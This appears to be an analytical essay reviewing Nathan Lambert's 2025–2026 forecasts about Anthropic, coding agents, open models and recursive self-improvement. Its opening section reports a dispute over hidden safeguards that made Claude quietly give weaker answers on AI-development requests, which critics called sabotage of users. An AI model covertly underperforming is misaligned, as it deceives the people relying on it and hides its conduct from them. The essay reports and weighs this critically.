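
Anthropic's stated reason was the risk of speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that technical limits would stop the developers most willing to break that ban.

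Lambert made three objections in Interconnects. First, he thought Anthropic was misleading its users, and he called a model that quietly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned AI". Second, he thought the limits would hurt researchers outside the leading laboratories, whose understanding of AI he considers essential to keeping it safe. He could no longer trust the best model in his own field. Third, he thought Anthropic was protecting its lead and presenting this as a safety measure. He asked why, if the danger was real, Anthropic didn't use a classifier and send these requests to a weaker model, as it did with the others.

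Anthropic announced this change on 10 June, the day after the launch, and revised the system card on 11 June. Flagged requests in the apps would now go visibly to an Opus model, and software developers would receive a reason for any refusal. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that a spokesperson said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Anthropic explained that it had chosen hidden limits to release the model quickly, and that they could be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Visible limits would cause more false alarms while the company improved the classifiers.

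Lambert added a note to his essay the same day. He gave Anthropic credit for the quick change and said it addressed a key concern but did not fully address "the trust that has been broken". In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) also welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the limits on AI development altogether.

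Zvi Mowshowitz criticized Lambert more harshly, citing his essay in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* as an example of an overheated reaction. Mowshowitz agreed that the hidden limits were a serious mistake, because even if they affected only 0.03% of requests, many more users would wonder whether a strange answer was sabotage. But he considered the matter mostly solved after the reversal, and thought Anthropic had good reason to stop rivals from building competing models with Fable. He also pointed out that every AI company suppresses some answers in ways users cannot see.

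That last argument doesn't quite resolve Lambert's point. Ordinary training gives every customer the same model, so people can learn its limits by using it. Anthropic's original safeguard changed the model for particular requests, so a researcher could test the model on one problem and get a weaker version on the next.

The evidence on Anthropic's motives is mixed. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group fast.ai, argued that a laboratory worried about runaway progress should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic could reply that its stated fear was about developers with weaker safeguards than its own, but outsiders would then have to accept its judgment of itself. Its spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the limits protected the American lead in chips and enforced the ban on competing systems. Safety and competition were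 both involved, as Lambert suspected, but the documents don't show that safety was a pretext.

His claim of harm to researchers is harder to test. He trains models, so the restricted topics overlapped with his work, but his launch-day essay did not report any answer that the limits had made worse. Because the limits were hidden, he would have had no reliable way to recognize such an answer. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's 0.03% estimate either, but users can now see each time Opus takes over.

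The system card no longer contains the passage that started the dispute. Anthropic recorded the replacement in a changelog and kept a short account of the first version in a section on the model's welfare. Anthropic says there that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, and that the version it launched did not increase that distress. Readers who want the original wording have to rely on people who quoted it at the time, including Lambert.

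## Forecasts about Anthropic and coding agents compared with events

In his May 2025 review of Claude 4, Lambert doubted that having the best coding model would get Anthropic to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and he expected its business to stay smaller than OpenAI's and Google's. He no longer doubts Anthropic's decision to focus on code, but he still defends much of the reasoning behind his AGI forecast.

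### Does the best coding model reach general AI first?

Lambert opposed the view that a laboratory with the best coding model can pull away from its rivals. Because AI research involves a great deal of programming, the argument goes, such a laboratory can do its research faster and use the results to build a better model. In Interconnects he named the "software-driven singularity" of *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as one version of this view. He considered the argument reasonable only if one assumes that the ability to implement ideas is what limits progress.

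He thought data, human attention and computing power limited it more. Labs improve their models through many small insights and long hours of work, mostly on data. Better coding tools would make this work smoother and let smaller teams do more of it. He called these "very strong marginal gains", but he did not expect anyone to look back on them as the key to AGI. He took the usage limits on Claude's website as a sign that Anthropic lacked computing power more than talent or a good research strategy.

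Lambert also asked why the benefits of Anthropic's lead in code had not begun to show. Claude 4 had gained little on benchmarks, while OpenAI and Google were improving at software and many other tasks. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's product chief, had said that AI wrote about 70% of the company's pull requests. Lambert suspected that this figure included every request with an AI as co-author, and pointed out that people still had to supervise work on complex code.

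This argument was weaker than the one about bottlenecks, because a delayed benefit looks the same as no benefit until it arrives. A year later, Fable 5 led on office work as well as code. But that doesn't prove the opposing view, because Anthropic has disclosed too little about Fable 5's training for outsiders to judge what the company's own coding tools contributed.

Lambert thought a lead in agents, which plan and use tools over many steps, was a better reason for optimism about Anthropic than a lead in code. He wrote that if one model were far enough ahead, its skill as an agent could reach "a far bigger market than just software". He counted Claude Code in Anthropic's favor and the company's weak Deep Research product, which compiles reports from web searches, against it. He expected the winner to become clearer later in 2026.

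Agents did spread beyond software. Latent Space's *How Clay Builds GTM Agents* reports that customers of Clay, which makes tools for sales teams, split their use almost evenly between Clay's own agent and outside harnesses such as Claude Code. But no company took a clear lead. According to *Codex from 0 to 10M Users* (2026), Codex's monthly users increased more than tenfold after January. In July, OpenAI announced that Codex and ChatGPT Work, a product for office tasks that runs on the Codex harness, had 10 million users between them.

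### The bet on code as a business

In the same review, Lambert wrote that OpenAI led among consumers, Google among businesses in general, and Anthropic among software engineers. He thought Anthropic's market would support a solid company, but one "heading for a much smaller ceiling".

His doubts eased gradually. By September 2025, in Interconnects' *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress and the path to general agents*, he called coding "arguably the last tractable, general domain of continued progress" that most people could experience for themselves. He thought chat had leveled off and that few people gained directly from better theoretical mathematics. He also thought AI's ability to do new science was too unproven for developers to target. That judgment soon became outdated. In November 2026 Willison relayed Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in the physics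 of black holes.

Lambert openly reversed his view in February 2026, in his essay on Opus 4.6. He wrote that he had been "skeptical of their bet on code", and that Anthropic "deserves serious credit for the focus of its vision". He blamed his skepticism on the "glitz" of announcements from OpenAI and Google, such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The announcements can explain only part of it, because those results came in July 2025, two months after the review. The review relied on his arguments about data, attention and computing power, which he did not withdraw in February.

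He made several strong claims for coding agents in the first half of 2026. In January he wrote in Interconnects that learning to work with them felt like a larger shift than learning to work with chat assistants. In February he thought they were the area "most likely for dramatic strides in performance", perhaps enough to meet definitions of AGI based on a remote worker. His late-May Interconnects essay *Some ideas for what comes next* describes agents like Claude Code and Codex as "the current best path to massive AI revenue growth". These claims are about coding agents in general, including OpenAI's as well as Anthropic's.

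Five days before Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, Lambert wrote that closed laboratories like Anthropic "look like some of the greatest businesses ever assembled". The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The market valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day of trading.

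None of this fits easily with a low ceiling for Anthropic. The flotation doesn't settle the whole forecast, since a share price reflects the profits investors expect rather than revenue already earned. Lambert had also compared Anthropic with OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's value alone isn't enough to judge that comparison. But he had expected a sound specialist business, and 18 months later he was citing Anthropic's success as a reason to believe in the closed model of development.

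Google's record with agents also fits poorly with Lambert's emphasis on resources. In his May 2026 Interconnects essay, he cited Epoch AI estimates that gave Google about 25% of AI computing power and Anthropic about 6%, yet he wrote that Google had no clear competitor to Claude Code or Codex. Google has many other uses for its chips, and Lambert thought its latest model suited products such as search and YouTube. Even so, the comparison favors the focus he had doubted in 2025. Google may now be catching up. In the chapter list of his December podcast, Lambert put "TRY IT!!!" beside the review of Gemini 4 Neon.

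### The predictions of January 2026

*Claude Code Hits Different*, the essay in which Lambert was most enthusiastic about Opus 4.5, also contains predictions for the rest of the year.

| Prediction | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software engineering will look very different by the end of 2026 | Borne out |
| Doubts about Claude's ability in complex codebases will collapse | Partly borne out |
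| The industry will shift in favor of small organizations and startups | Partly borne out |
| Context and speed could both grow tenfold by the end of 2026 | Not yet known |

The change in software engineering is visible in the routines of programmers who write about their work. Claude Code or Codex now opens the pull requests for most changes to Willison's projects. Willison's *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* lists topics including that the bottleneck has moved to testing and that he can no longer estimate how long software will take. Willison is an early adopter, but the growth of Codex suggests that many others have changed their habits too. The prediction was also fairly safe. Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since". If Karpathy was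 right, the change had begun before Lambert forecast it.

Doubts about complex codebases are harder to track because Lambert was predicting what engineers would believe. He expected enthusiasts to answer their friends' complaints with "skill issue", meaning the user was at fault. Claude's abilities have grown. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a "50% horizon" of about 12 hours, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. But a company that has to maintain its code for years needs a higher success rate and code that stays tidy.

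Anthropic's advice for Fable 5.2, which Willison quotes, describes a weakness of this kind. In tests on small tasks, the model merged duplicated code into one shared function in fewer than 10% of runs. When the prompt added that the model owned and maintained the codebase, it did so in about 75%. Duplication matters little in a short script but can make a large program hard to change. The result also gives the "skill issue" reply some support, since one added sentence was enough to get the model to merge the code in most runs. Lambert estimated in September 2025 that agents would build complex production codebases in about 2027, though one reader commented on Interconnects that his team was already doing so with Claude Code.

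Both small organizations and the largest ones have gained. The nonprofit leader who writes The Roots of Progress, a former software engineer, had not had time to code for several years. He says agents are helping people like him clear old backlogs of product ideas and bug fixes. Lambert wrote in May that he expected agents to let him expand Interconnects' research widely. But in the same essay he revised the forecast, saying he now expected AI to push companies toward two extremes, with the biggest growing larger than ever and tiny ones selling specialized expertise, while many knowledge workers who fit neither would become less employable.

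Later events fit the revised version better. In November, Lambert reported that startups that run models for customers were struggling to get chips because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much capacity. In January he had also expected bespoke software to matter more than a few giant products, but anyone who builds it with Claude Code or Codex depends on one of the largest AI companies.

Lambert's forecast about context and speed began with a remark by the analyst Doug O'Laughlin that Claude with 100 times the context window and 100 times the speed would be AGI. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that "we definitely could get the first 10X of both" by the end of 2026, as companies brought new computing capacity online. This is closer to a possibility than a prediction. He gave no starting figures and did not say whether a larger context meant a bigger window or more text that the model could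 use well. The signs on speed are not encouraging, since Willison found Fable 5 slow in June and Lambert still described computing power as scarce in November.

### An open-weight Mythos

Lambert's forecasts about open models have had a mixed record since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he argued that the prospect of an open-weight equivalent was not a reason to stop open development. He guessed that few attackers could run a model of that size because it would need around 100 high-end chips, at about $10,000 a day, and he thought defenders could use similar models to harden their software. He admitted large uncertainty about how much special expertise had gone into Mythos and how vulnerable the world's software was. In May he did not expect an open-weight Mythos that year, but by early autumn he judged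 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had reached the same level. He took the lack of visible disaster as evidence that an open Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by this view "but I’m nervous about it". He doubted that "fine" was the right word and gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. Two weeks later he called a major hack driven by a popular Chinese open-weight model "a matter of when, not if".

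### Self-improvement with friction

Lambert returned to the research question in March 2026, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. By then he accepted that AI tools were "abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs". The article is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI keeps improving itself, each round yields more than the last, and progress runs away. This can happen only if nothing slows the process down. Lambert expected models to become central to their own development, but with so much friction that progress would look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

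He thinks one source of friction is that agents can automate only narrow research. An agent can work on a single score, such as a model's error in predicting text, but lowering that error does not reliably give users a better product, and researchers have to balance many goals at once. He estimated that over 90% of the challenge in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other tasks. This estimate is a rule of thumb, but it is based on his own work in the field.

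Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents, citing Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a job can run in parallel on *n* workers, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*). If 90% of a research project can run in parallel, ten agents make it about 5.3 times as fast and a hundred make it about 9.2 times as fast, but no number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast. In his account, the parts that stay slow are the judgment of the best few researchers and the time needed to run experiments. The argument is weak because the limit holds only while *p* stays the same, and it rises if models learn to exercise that judgment too.

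The last source of friction is competition for money and chips within each company. Lambert wrote in March that this "isn’t a substantial friction", but when he restated his case in September, he called it a major factor.

At least one measure already looks more exponential than linear. Mozilla, using METR's data, found that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, or increases about 4.5-fold a year. Laboratories have also been rapidly increasing their spending on computing, so the trend does not show that models are speeding up their own development. But Lambert's forecast is hard to test because he named no measure for it.

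The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 reports that all its authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

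In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) accepted a large speedup but disagreed about where it would lead. He expected the cycle of designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster in the near future, while people would still be slow to form hypotheses and build intuition. He warned against confusing the results of running thousands of agents, which depend on spending more on computing, with the results of self-improvement. He suspected, though he was very unsure, that the anxious culture of the San Francisco laboratories explained much of their alarm. Foundational breakthroughs that require imagination would change his mind.

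Three days later, in the podcast *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, Lambert (2026) asked Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI what the laboratories might be seeing. Denain was most struck by OpenAI's report that its researchers' spending on Codex was doubling every month. He thought they were probably getting a lot of value from it, but that some of the rise could come from researchers moving work from ChatGPT to Codex. He did not consider the figures strong evidence of an intelligence explosion within six months. He suggested that a better warning sign would be a sudden jump in how efficiently the laboratories' pretraining teams use computing power.

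Lambert's timetable has become fairly short. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) considered it reasonable to predict that AI would automate pretraining research in two to three years, at least the choice of architecture and data for current kinds of models. He also expected models to become superhuman at engineering large systems of chips. In November, he described a Cornell lecture about which of his own projects AI could nearly automate (Lambert, 2026, *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*). On 2 December, he and Brand discussed the subject again in a podcast segment on "RSI limits".

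The two forecasts now differ mainly about whether AI will take over the judgment in research as well as much of the work. The AI Futures Project's answer can be checked at the end of 2027. If AI can replace the best researchers by then, Lambert will have been wrong about the bottleneck that has been central to his argument since May 2025. Faster experiments alone would not prove him wrong, because he expects those too.
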